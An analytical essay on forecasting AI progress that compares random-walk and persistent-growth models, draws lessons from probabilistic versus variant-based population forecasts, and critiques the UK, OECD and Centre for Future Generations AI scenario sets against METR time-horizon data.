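Here $\mu$ is the average growth rate over the very long run, and $\rho_m$ is close to 1, so $m_t$ can stay above or below $\mu$ for decades. The shocks $e_t$ determine how far it moves from $\mu$. Müller and colleagues had to assume a size for these slow changes at the start, and 118 years of data hardly altered it. For the United States, the resulting 67% range for average growth over 50 years was 0.6% to 2.7% a year. When they assumed larger slow changes, the range widened and the median fell, because the model then treated more of the recent slowdown in rich countries as lasting.

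They tested the model by forecasting from earlier dates. The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic, with about half of the countries ending up in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions, measured relative to the global trend. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did much better.

A slow component can matter a lot over long periods and still be almost invisible from year to year. *Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) makes this point about American output, investment and other series from 1948 to 2019, in which short-run variation is so large that the usual correlations between distant quarters are near zero. The same would hold for AI if yearly shocks to growth had a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings and uncertainty about the lasting growth rate had a standard deviation of only 0.3. The correlation between any two years' growth would then be 0.1,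 and it would take about 400 years of data to distinguish the correlation between neighbouring years from zero with reasonable confidence. Yet after ten years, uncertainty about the lasting rate would account for more than half of the variance of the level.

There is no standard value to borrow from other series. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on 136 national series, most about 150 years long. For variables such as growth in output per person, models in which departures fade did reasonably well up to 25 years ahead. For interest rates, a random walk in the rate itself worked better. None of the six models gave reliable ranges 50 years ahead.

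*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a new random shock arrives at every instant, and the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles. A shock that raises output therefore speeds up later growth, even though it gives no information about later shocks. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the median date at which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that growth could rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, and not as a literal prediction.

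Because each shock in this model is independent of earlier ones, the forecast depends on the level of output in 2019 and ignores how long growth had been steady before then. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, whereas the model implies that growth should have accelerated. If that steadiness has a lasting cause, the forecast of 2047 is too early. Slower population growth is one possible cause, since it means fewer new people to have ideas. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s.

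METR's record of time horizons starts in 2019, so it is even less able to show which kind of path AI is following. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the newer part of the record, and they matched the past about equally well. The average date at which AI reaches a horizon of 125 years is July 2032 with steady exponential growth and December 2029 with accelerating growth described by a quadratic curve. With a curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches that horizon. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data did not move the estimate of that date from the initial assumption, much as the economic data had not moved the estimate of slow changes in growth.

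Forecasters usually assume one kind of path when they publish intervals for arrival dates. METR's *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* varied the data at random 10,000 times to see how far the date of a one-month horizon would move. The resulting range doesn't account for future changes in the trend or doubts about how well the tasks represent real work. METR thought these two sources accounted for most of its uncertainty.

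### Scenarios and complete persistence

A set of scenarios seems to avoid the problem, because each one follows a path from year to year and can give a reason for its speed. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations that runs from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, gives the reason that AI may speed up its own development. A reader who accepts this has grounds that no fan could provide for expecting one fast year to follow another.

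But while scenarios that differ by speed discourage readers from assuming a random walk, they usually assume that each path keeps the same speed throughout. Each of the OECD's possibilities for 2030, from a stall to an acceleration, describes a single tendency for the whole period. A two-year stall followed by rapid growth fits none of them. In the worked example, a typical set would have a slow path at 2.25 doublings a year, a middle path at 3 and a fast path at 3.75. After a first year of 3.75, a reader would naturally conclude that the fast scenario was coming true and expect 15 doublings by year four. If the shocks are independent, this forecast is too high by a factor of nearly five when measured in hours.

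Reversals are hard to include in a scenario set because there are so many possible ones. If each of four years can be either fast or slow, 14 of the 16 possible paths change speed at least once. A set with one fast and one slow scenario covers only the two that don't. AI progress has probably changed speed already, in April 2024 by Ho and colleagues' estimate, so a scenario written in 2023 that extended the old rate to 2027 would have missed the change.

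A scenario can include a turning point, and a known driver can help the writer decide where to put it. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown but also allowed for faster progress if AI became useful enough in research. Each additional turning point makes the scenario more informative but less likely to happen exactly as written.

### The case for the random walk

Most of the evidence on past technologies favours accumulating shocks, as Farmer and Lafond's tests on costs showed. Their data also contain large lasting differences, but mainly between technologies. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, while the cost of nuclear power in the United States doubled or tripled over its history and the price of coal has shown no trend in 150 years. An early result is therefore useful for working out what kind of technology is being forecast, but once there is a long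 record, another good year adds much less information.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the yearly shock was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Extending this relationship to three doublings a year would give a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.3 doublings, depending on the fitted curve, and a surprise of 0.75 doublings would then be unremarkable. This is a long extrapolation, because it moves from costs to a different kind of measure and because the fastest improver in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year. Still, the relationship is a reason not to treat one unusually good year for AI as proof of a new growth rate.

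Some surprises come from the measurements rather than from AI development. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model reduced the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A 20% reduction is about 0.3 doublings, or more than 40% of the first-year surprise in the worked example. It would have been wrong to attribute that part of the original figures to a new training method.

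Disappointing results can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven percentage points too high. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems and the shortfall might be due to chance.

Forecasters often have to respond to real progress and revised measurements at once. Two members of the AI Futures Project had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After several months of faster progress than they expected, they shortened their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Over four years, the change from 5.5 months to 4 adds more than three doublings and makes the final horizon nearly ten times as long. The two forecasters based the revision on new models that stayed on the fast trend,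 further analysis of older results, and the steeper trend from METR's revised set of tasks.

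## What population forecasters learned from comparing the two

Demography is the closest precedent for choosing between fan charts and scenario sets, because population forecasters have applied both to the same quantities and argued over the results for decades. Statistical offices traditionally publish a medium forecast with a high and a low variant, which form a very simple scenario set. From the 1980s on, a growing number of demographers wanted probability distributions instead. Much of their criticism of the variants concerned the serial correlation they assume.

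A population forecast starts with the number of people of each age and sex and applies assumptions about births, deaths and migration year by year. The high and low variants typically assume that women have more or fewer children than in the medium forecast. In 1999, for example, Statistics Norway expected between 401,000 and 436,000 children aged 6 to 12 in 2010, depending on whether women had an average of 1.5 or 2.1 children. Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2002), in *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, objected that the variants came with no probabilities, although people planning schools need to know whether such a range has a 30% or a 90% chance of containing the actual number.

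### Perfect correlation

Variants also tie together things that can move separately, so attaching a probability to the range would not have solved the problem. In a high variant, fertility that is high in the first year stays high in every later year. The variant usually combines high fertility with long lives, and in a world forecast it has high fertility in every country at once. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming perfect correlation over time, between the components of population change, and between countries.

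Statistics Norway's forecast for 2050 shows how low and high variants can understate uncertainty. It put the number of people aged 67 and over at 911,000 if population growth was low and 1,244,000 if it was high. But the old-age ratio, the number of people aged 67 and over divided by the number aged 20 to 66, matters more for pensions. That ratio was 0.364 in the low variant and 0.360 in the high one, which made its value half a century ahead look almost certain.

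These figures imply about 2.5 million people of working age in the low variant and 3.5 million in the high one. Both age groups are larger in the high variant, so the ratio of pensioners to workers hardly changes. Combining the larger number of pensioners with the smaller number of workers would give a ratio of 0.50, and the opposite combination would give 0.26, but neither variant includes these combinations. Keilman and colleagues' probabilistic forecast gave a two-in-three chance that the ratio would be between 0.31 and 0.44.

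Other combinations of assumptions give falsely narrow ranges for different quantities. The US Census Bureau's highest variant combined high fertility with low mortality and high immigration. In its 1992 forecast for 2050, this gave a range of about 26% either side of the middle figure for the working-age population and 27% for the elderly, but only 3% for the old-age ratio. The US Social Security Administration's actuaries instead combined high fertility with high mortality, and got a wide range for the ratio but a narrow one for total population. *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), a chapter of the National Research Council report *Beyond Six Billion*, concluded that no pair of variants can show the uncertainty in every quantity of interest.

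Correlation between countries causes a similar problem. The panel measured the errors in four past UN forecasts, used them to simulate 10,000 possible futures, and compared the resulting 95% intervals with the range between the UN's high and low variants. The widths below are percentages of the central forecast 50 years ahead.

| Population | 95% interval | UN high–low range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries (median) | 73% | 31% |
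| Ten world regions (median) | 45% | 32% |
| World | 22% | 32% |

Forecast errors for different countries partly cancel when the countries are added together, so uncertainty relative to population is smaller for the world than for a single country. The UN's variants did not account for this cancelling, so their range stayed equally wide relative to population. That made it much too narrow for a typical country and too wide for the world. The UN's low variant also showed world population falling after 2040, but population fell between 2030 and 2050 in only 9 of the 10,000 simulated futures. The National Research Council advised forecasters to replace variants gradually with probabilistic methods.

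A statistical office can answer that its variants only describe alternative futures and were never meant to measure uncertainty. Keilman and colleagues accept that some offices use variants this way, and much of the criticism does not apply to those offices. Statistics Norway could not use this defence, because it presented its variants as showing the uncertainty around the medium forecast.

### Random scenarios and time series

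Some demographers tried to add probabilities to expert scenarios. In the simplest version, experts give a probability distribution for a rate, such as births per woman, in the last year of the forecast. A computer picks a value from that distribution, draws a smooth path to it from today's rate, and repeats this hundreds of times. The result is a fan of scenarios, each moving steadily toward its own target. *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts* (Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li, 2004) compares this method with one that estimates yearly fluctuations from historical data.

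They began with an imaginary population growing by 2.8% a year. The experts' target for growth 50 years later was 2%, with a 90% chance of a figure between 1% and 3%. In the rival time-series model, the growth factor $R_t$ (1.02 for growth of 2%) moved around its long-run average $R_M$ according to

$$R_t - R_M = \rho\,(R_{t-1} - R_M) + e_t,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of each departure that survives into the next year and $e_t$ is a new shock. Tuljapurkar and colleagues gave both models the same long-run average and variance for growth, so any differences had to come from the shape of the paths. Across 500 simulations of each, the random scenarios spread out smoothly and never crossed, while the time-series paths were irregular and crossed often.

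They considered a $\rho$ of 0.9 typical of human fertility. With that value, their equations make the time-series forecast of population nearly six times as wide as the random-scenario forecast after 10 years and more than twice as wide after 25. The widths are almost equal by year 50 because the differences in growth between the random scenarios persist.

The same early departure from the central path still changes the two forecasts by very different amounts. If the population is 5% above that path after 25 years, it will be about 21% above it by year 50 in the random scenarios, because growth must still be heading for a high target. In the time-series model, most of the unusual growth fades, so the population is expected to be less than 7% above the path by year 50.

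The UN's record suggests that ranges made from smooth variants are too narrow in the early years. The National Research Council found that the high–low range in world forecasts published since 1960 contained the actual population only half the time 5 or 10 years ahead, but almost every time 15 or more years ahead.

Tuljapurkar and colleagues also made both kinds of forecast for the United States from 1997 to 2096. They estimated the time-series models of fertility and mortality from 1933 to 1996 data. For the random scenarios they used targets close to official ones, with 1.6 to 2.2 births per woman and a life expectancy of 79.5 to 88.3 years in 2096. The average forecasts were similar, but the time-series intervals were far wider and widened faster. The old-age ratio was also much less persistent in the time-series forecast, where its correlation with the starting value fell to about 0.3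 within 25 years. In the random scenarios, the correlation was still nearly 0.8 after 90 years.

The difference in width came mainly from the official fertility range, which was much narrower than past fluctuations would justify, so it is weak evidence about scenarios in general. An earlier expert forecast for North America had used a range of 1.4 to 2.3 births per woman by 2010. Experts could have widened the random-scenario fan by choosing wider targets, but its paths would have stayed just as smooth.

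The low correlation in the time-series forecast is also partly due to an assumption. Tuljapurkar and colleagues fixed long-run average fertility at the Social Security Administration's medium figure, so any departure from it eventually faded. If they had treated that average as uncertain, some paths would have stayed high or low for the whole century. They acknowledged that they had exaggerated the contrast by comparing pure versions of the two methods, and they recommended hybrids. By then, developers of the random-scenario method had begun adding yearly fluctuations to its paths.

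### Adjusting scenarios to match a fan

Offices had practical reasons to keep their variants. Staff knew how to make them, and readers could understand statements like "if fertility is this high, the population will be this large". Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, report another objection, that probabilistic forecasts are too mechanical and ignore what demographers know about the causes of births and deaths. They thought this objection was fair for methods that rely only on past data, but less fair for methods that use expert arguments.

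Goldstein (2004), in *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, looked for a way to keep variants and still get the probabilities approximately right. The method relies on fertility being more uncertain in any one year than on average over several decades. For the United States, the range for the long-run average is about 60% as wide as the range for a single year. A variant that keeps fertility at the edge of the single-year range for decades therefore exaggerates the uncertainty in total population. So assuming perfect correlation can make a forecast too wide or too narrow, depending on which range the forecaster uses.

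Goldstein instead set the high and low variants at the edges of the 95% range for average fertility since the start of the forecast. For the US female population, this produced a range for total population that almost exactly matched the range from a full simulation.

A second step corrected the old-age ratio. If $X$ is the number of elderly people and $Y$ the number of working age, with averages $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, the variance of their ratio is approximately

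$$\sigma^2_{X/Y} \approx \left(\frac{\mu_X}{\mu_Y}\right)^2 \left(c_X^2 + c_Y^2 - 2\rho_{XY}\, c_X c_Y\right),$$

where $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are the standard deviations as fractions of the averages, and $\rho_{XY}$ is the correlation between the two groups. In the medium forecast for 2040, there were 32.2 million elderly women and 78.9 million of working age, a ratio of 0.41. The standard deviations were about 7% and 10%. When the correlation is 1, as in ordinary variants, the last term cancels most of the other two, and the variants gave a range of only 0.39 to 0.43. In the full simulation the correlation was close to zero for most of the century, because the size of the older group depends on mortality and that of the younger group mainly on fertility. Setting it to zero widened the range to between 0.31 and 0.51, about five times as wide.

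The adjusted variants worked well for about the first 60 years and for broad age groups. But they match the full simulation only in the spread at each date. Goldstein warned against relying on them for questions that depend on the whole path, such as whether a pension fund will stay solvent. A fund may survive a brief shortage of workers in 2040 but not one that begins in 2025 and lasts for decades, even if the old-age ratio in 2040 is the same in both.

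### Conditional forecasts of population

Forecasters can also use a full simulation to answer the "what if" questions that make scenarios attractive. In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2003) simulated 2,000 futures of world population from 2000 and sorted them by average fertility and life expectancy up to 2050. Among futures with middling life expectancy, the median population in 2050 was 7.7 billion in the third with the lowest fertility and 10.0 billion in the third with the highest. The 80% intervals, 7.0 to 8.3 billion and 9.0 to 10.9 billion, did not overlap. Life expectancy mattered less. Among futures with middling fertility, the median rose only from 8.3 billion in the group with the lowest life expectancy to 9.2 billion in the group with the highest.

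Each group is a conditional forecast that works much like a scenario, with a named cause. Unlike an ordinary variant, it also has its own probability and range, and fertility can vary from year to year within it.

Sanderson and colleagues then used the same simulations to see how the forecast would change by 2010, splitting the 2,000 paths by whether population that year was above or below its median. The median for 2100 was 8.41 billion across all paths, 9.33 billion in the upper half and 7.65 billion in the lower half. The chance of more than 12 billion people in 2100 was 17.5% in the upper half and 3.6% in the lower. A larger population in 2010 has more future parents and is often younger, and the high fertility behind it tends to continue for a while.

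The probabilities a forecaster gave in 2000 could still have been sound even if the forecaster raised the 2100 forecast by almost a billion in 2010. Ten years of evidence also leaves most of the uncertainty in place, narrowing the 2050 range relative to the median by only about a fifth. An ordinary fan chart doesn't give these figures, which depend on how persistent the simulation assumes departures in fertility and mortality to be. Here, each year's departures had a correlation of about 0.96 with those of the year before.

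### Current practice and past accuracy

The UN has adopted the probabilistic method but kept its variants. It published its first official probabilistic forecasts for all countries in 2014. For *World Population Prospects 2024*, its Population Division simulated 2,000 paths for each country and published 80% and 95% intervals. Fertility can fluctuate along a path, and the model allows for correlation between countries that share a border, a region or a colonial past. The medium forecast uses the average fertility and mortality from these simulations.

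The UN also publishes 13 scenarios without probabilities. The high and low variants still set fertility half a child above or below the medium in every country from 2034 onwards, so they still assume perfect correlation across countries and over time. Most of the others help separate the causes of population change. For example, comparing the no-migration scenario with the medium forecast shows how much migration adds to or subtracts from a country's population.

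Some of the UN's best-known results also require simulated paths. The Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) quotes the head of the Population Division as saying there is about an 80% chance that world population will peak this century. A peak is a rise followed by a fall, so the separate spreads at each date aren't enough to calculate that probability.

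National offices have moved more slowly. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, names only those of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Italy as publishing probabilistic forecasts. Such forecasts can also differ widely in how much uncertainty they show. One forecast for France, starting from 2003, gave an 80% interval 25.7 million people wide for 2050. A later one, which looked about as far ahead, gave an 80% interval only 6.9 million wide for 2070. Both forecasts give precise probabilities, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of how much experts agree.

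Keilman also checked some older probabilistic forecasts against what happened. Those for the total populations of Norway and the Netherlands did quite well. The French forecast scored badly because its estimate of the starting population was wrong. In Norway, forecasters had expected too little immigration after the European Union admitted new members, which led to errors for particular age groups. They could not easily have predicted this from past fluctuations in migration, but they could have described it in advance in a scenario about EU enlargement if they had thought to write one.

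### What carries over to AI

The warning about combining drivers applies to AI. Suppose a scenario set has a fast scenario with high investment and high revenue, and a slow one with little of either. The ratio of revenue to investment might be similar in both, and so look as certain as Norway's old-age ratio. The set would omit the case that matters most to companies' lenders, in which investment is high but revenue disappoints. However, the assumption of perfect correlation is probably less wrong for AI than for population. Fertility and mortality are nearly independent in rich countries, whereas the drivers of AI reinforce one another, because better models attract investment, which pays for the compute to train their successors.

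Demographers also have far better data than AI forecasters. The UN's population estimates go back to 1950, and it can judge how fertility will behave after a long decline from the 39 countries and territories that have already had one. AI forecasters have one short history and no comparable cases. Population also changes slowly, since most of the women who will give birth in the next 25 years have already been born. Data centres under construction show some of the compute that will be available, but only a few years ahead. Demographers can even rule out some results as absurd, while nobody knows what limits to set on the growth of AI capabilities. Several demographers found that their time-series models gave implausibly wide ranges for fertility, so they used judgement to narrow the ranges, for example by restricting fertility to between zero and four children per woman.

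The case against assuming perfect serial correlation is stronger the longer a forecast runs relative to how long surprises last. In the American fertility model that Goldstein used, a departure from the average shrinks by about 3% a year, so half remains after 21 years. A variant that stays high for a century is therefore very unlikely, but about 85% of a departure would remain after five years, so a constant high path would be a reasonable approximation over that period. Most AI forecasts look only a few years ahead. If surprises in AI growth lasted as long as those in American fertility, constant-speed scenarios would work well for these forecasts. But if the effects on growth faded after a year or two, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, the same scenarios would greatly overstate what one fast year implies about the next four.

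## How sets of AI scenarios are built around drivers

Demographers produce a population variant by changing a few rates and calculating the result. AI scenario sets usually start from a longer list of factors, including some that nobody can measure precisely, such as how well governments cooperate. The writers list possible values for each factor, rule out combinations that could not occur together, and turn a handful of the rest into stories.

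### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

British officials prepared the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly, as material for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They first identified five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each factor they described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations.

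The Government Office for Science then tested each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were incoherent or implausible, a technique called morphological analysis. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The checks removed 19 combinations and the vote removed eight, so a future can be missing from the final set even though nobody thought it unlikely.

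The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same technique on nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and explained why it eliminated some of them. One factor is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win a race for AI supremacy. Another is whether AI can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process. The Centre ruled out combinations with a race but no such speed-up, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority until AI was rapidly improving itself. Any pair of values for two factors appears in a quarter of the combinations, so this judgement removed 128. The judgement is questionable, because governments might start racing when they expect the speed-up, before anyone has achieved it.

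The Centre ruled out other combinations for different reasons. If an American company leads every rival by at least a year, its lead over China can't also be less than a year, so the Centre dropped that combination unless an international agreement coordinates development. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not misused on a large scale. It did this to keep the set small and because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that include misuse therefore doesn't indicate how likely misuse is.

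With more factors, checking every combination by hand becomes impractical. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, reports that Kilian and colleagues started with 14 factors that had 47 possible values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked experts how each factor would turn out and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the four resulting scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. A scenario set can therefore depend heavily on forecasts even if it shows no probabilities.

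### Causes and outcomes in the British update

For its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept the method but changed the factors. It separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing their workers. It also moved limits on compute and data from the ownership factor to the capability factor. Each of the six resulting factors has a scale from 1 to 5.

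| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these factors, such as job losses and adoption, are mainly outcomes that depend on what AI can do, as well as on laws and public attitudes. Cooperation is both a cause and an effect, since better AI gives governments more to compete over and their conflicts can cut off the supply of chips. The capability score also combines a cause with its effect, because the definition of a score of 1 includes both constraints that slow progress and what AI can do as a result. The set deliberately excludes one driver by assuming no new action by the British government,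 so that officials can test policies against the scenarios.

The stories explain more about causes than the scores do. Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI in 2030 is almost identical in the two scenarios. In Slow Burn, the causes are scarce compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A chart of AI capability would show the same bend in both cases, but what happens next should differ. Peace could restore the supply of chips in Open Frontier, whereas the Government Office for Science suggests that the slowdown in Slow Burn would last until researchers found a fundamentally new design.

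The two faster trajectories also differ in the effect of automating AI research. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI automates much of this research, but the returns diminish as compute and good data run short. In Take-Off, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement. To tell these futures apart, an observer would watch how much progress automated research produces, as well as how fast AI is improving.

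The Government Office for Science says the real future could move from one scenario to another, and some of the scenarios contain turning points. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups and holds back the British economy, but the market has mostly recovered by 2030. This is the closest the set comes to the kind of passing accident found in a random walk, but it has a lasting effect because AI developers put more effort into infrastructure and products and less into better software.

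### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD organises its scenarios only by the speed of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes each outcome with nine indicators of ability, on which a score of 5 means roughly human level. In "Stalls", the scores in 2030 are the same as in late 2024.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
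| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores describe outcomes, and a separate account gives the causes of each future. Progress stalls if larger models and more training in reasoning stop bringing gains, or if investment collapses. It slows if researchers have already made the easy discoveries and returns on investment fall. It continues if compute and data keep growing, or if new algorithms matter as much as those of the past decade. It accelerates if these gains combine with breakthroughs and AI contributes increasingly to its own development.

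The main scenarios assume that the nine abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, which resembles the perfect correlation in population variants. The OECD relaxes this assumption with two variations on each scenario. "Forgetful AI" is a version of "Continues" in which memory and learning lag behind, which also holds back social skills and problem solving. "Digital-Only AI" is another, in which AI makes little progress with physical tasks. All eight variations change which abilities improve, and none covers a change of speed partway to 2030, although the OECD acknowledges that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

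To make the speeds concrete, the OECD extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In "Stalls", the horizon doubles once more and stays there. In the other three, each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, with $r$ equal to 1.3 in "Slows", 1 in "Continues" and 0.9 in "Accelerates". If the first doubling takes seven months, then $n$ doublings take

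$$7\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) \text{ months}.$$

In "Slows" the time horizon doubles fewer than five times by mid-2030 and reaches two days. In "Continues" it doubles eight times and reaches 24 days. These are 24-hour days, so the total is 576 hours, or about three and a half months of one person's work. In "Accelerates" the doubling times never add up to more than 70 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon would become infinite in 2031. The OECD does not extend any curve past one month, because it doubts that time horizons mean much beyond that. It also calls the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary". The "Accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up and in 2034 with a 3% speed-up.

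None of these curves includes shocks, so readers are more likely to overestimate how long the pace of a fast year will last than to mistake the curves for random walks.

### Scenarios that branch

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges five scenarios by the speed of progress and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. The Centre admits it did not define these dimensions precisely. Each scenario has two endings. The table also gives the factor by which the largest training run initially grows each year.

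| Scenario | Growth in compute | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | 3 | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | 3.5 | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

Of the three sets, the one from the Centre for Future Generations separates causes from outcomes most carefully. The Centre began with 25 factors and kept nine as the core of its scenarios. It classed others as upstream causes, including a global recession, a shortage of training data and a Chinese move against Taiwan, and classed job losses and the number of AI users as downstream results. The division is imperfect. The Centre wanted the nine core factors to be as independent as possible, yet it ruled out an arms race without automated research because it thought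 an arms race depended on such research. It also left out of the core several causes that would speed up or slow down AI progress, such as data, chips and money, so these appear only in the stories.

The stories proceed year by year, and some share a history until an event separates them. In Plateau, progress is disappointing until early 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors pull out, and nobody trains a larger one in 2028. In the second, the model works reliably over long periods and the boom resumes. A competitor releases an open-weight model that is almost as good, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

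The result of the training run is much like a coin toss, since the shared history gives little reason to expect one ending over the other. But it affects later growth, unlike a toss in a random walk, because it determines whether companies invest in the next model. Other endings also depend on events with lasting effects. An invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute in Hot war, and a serious AI accident does the same in both endings of Diplomacy.

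### Whether the labels explain the trend

Words like "slows" and "continues" describe the slope of a trend, but explaining it also requires a cause that would help a reader judge when the slope might change again.

The OECD's labels often fail this test because each fits many possible causes. Progress could slow because easy discoveries run out, investment falls, electricity runs short, the public becomes wary or governments intervene. The OECD adds that technical limits could slow progress even if investment and public support stay high. Someone who learned in 2030 that progress had slowed would still not know whether more money would help. The OECD's historical comparisons are more useful. Airliners stopped getting faster at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and extra spending could not remove that limit. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s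 because researchers had found most of what their methods could find, so a new method might speed it up again.

The labels also depend on the trend chosen as the baseline. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would double about 16 times between GPT-5's release and mid-2030, about as many times as in the OECD's "Accelerates" curve. A forecaster who expects today's pace to continue therefore agrees with the OECD's most extreme scenario.

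The British trajectories have the same weakness, since the Government Office for Science defines them as a slowdown, continuation or take-off relative to current trends. The separate stories for Slow Burn and Open Frontier partly make up for this. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to explaining fast progress, because it defines it as growth driven by automated AI research. However, its categories leave out rapid progress from other sources, such as a new kind of model designed by people.

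### What has happened since

The OECD used information up to October 2025 and published its scenarios in February 2026. That same month, the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, above the 4.6 hours at which the "Stalls" curve levels off. AI could still plateau before 2030, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

The other three curves have been little more accurate. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the horizon in November 2026 should have been about 8.5 hours in "Slows", 10 in "Continues" and 11 in "Accelerates". METR reported up to 27 hours. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but progress has been faster than in any of the four scenarios, mainly because the OECD started from an outdated doubling time. The gaps between the three curves after 15 months are also much smaller than METR's measurement errors, so even a result close to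 the curves could not have shown which one AI was following.

In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, capabilities level off by late 2026 and a lack of investment keeps companies from training larger models. Neither has happened. For 2025, the Centre expected a score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, of at most about 1 in Plateau and 1.21 in Take-off. The actual score was 1.13. But the condition that defines the Centre's faster scenarios, that AI makes research at least three times as fast, may not yet hold. METR's central estimate of the overall speed-up in progress at Anthropic was about two times.

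The British scenarios are harder to compare with events, because progress in both of the slow ones slows only after 2028. But their description of AI in 2030 already looks too modest for software. In both, AI can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days, and a 27-hour time horizon is already more than three working days. In the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that take a month or longer. At the latest pace METR has measured, horizons will reach one working month around September 2027. Both slow scenarios could still prove right that people will remain better than AI at open-ended work, such as setting strategy or negotiating, which time horizons do not measure.

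The first British set has become outdated faster. In its slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI improves only somewhat between the early 2020s and 2030. In the 2026 update, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

### The case for giving no probabilities

None of the three sets gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that AI involves "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data and calculation cannot establish the probabilities. The OECD interviewed nine experts, who had little confidence in their own predictions. Forecasters' early record on AI gives some support to this caution. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament begun in 2019 in which forecasts about AI barely beat chance, and another in which AI experts and skilled forecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction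 after months of debate. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate on most benchmarks, but they were made only a year ahead.

Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those that nobody has prepared for, without first agreeing on how likely they are. Defence planners prepare this way for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack because the harm would be so great. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around comfortable futures just because they seem probable, and think that plans for harder cases often work in easier ones too.

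They also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. Their examples include an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The second example discourages readers from treating growth as a random walk, because automated research is a driver that could keep growth high for years.

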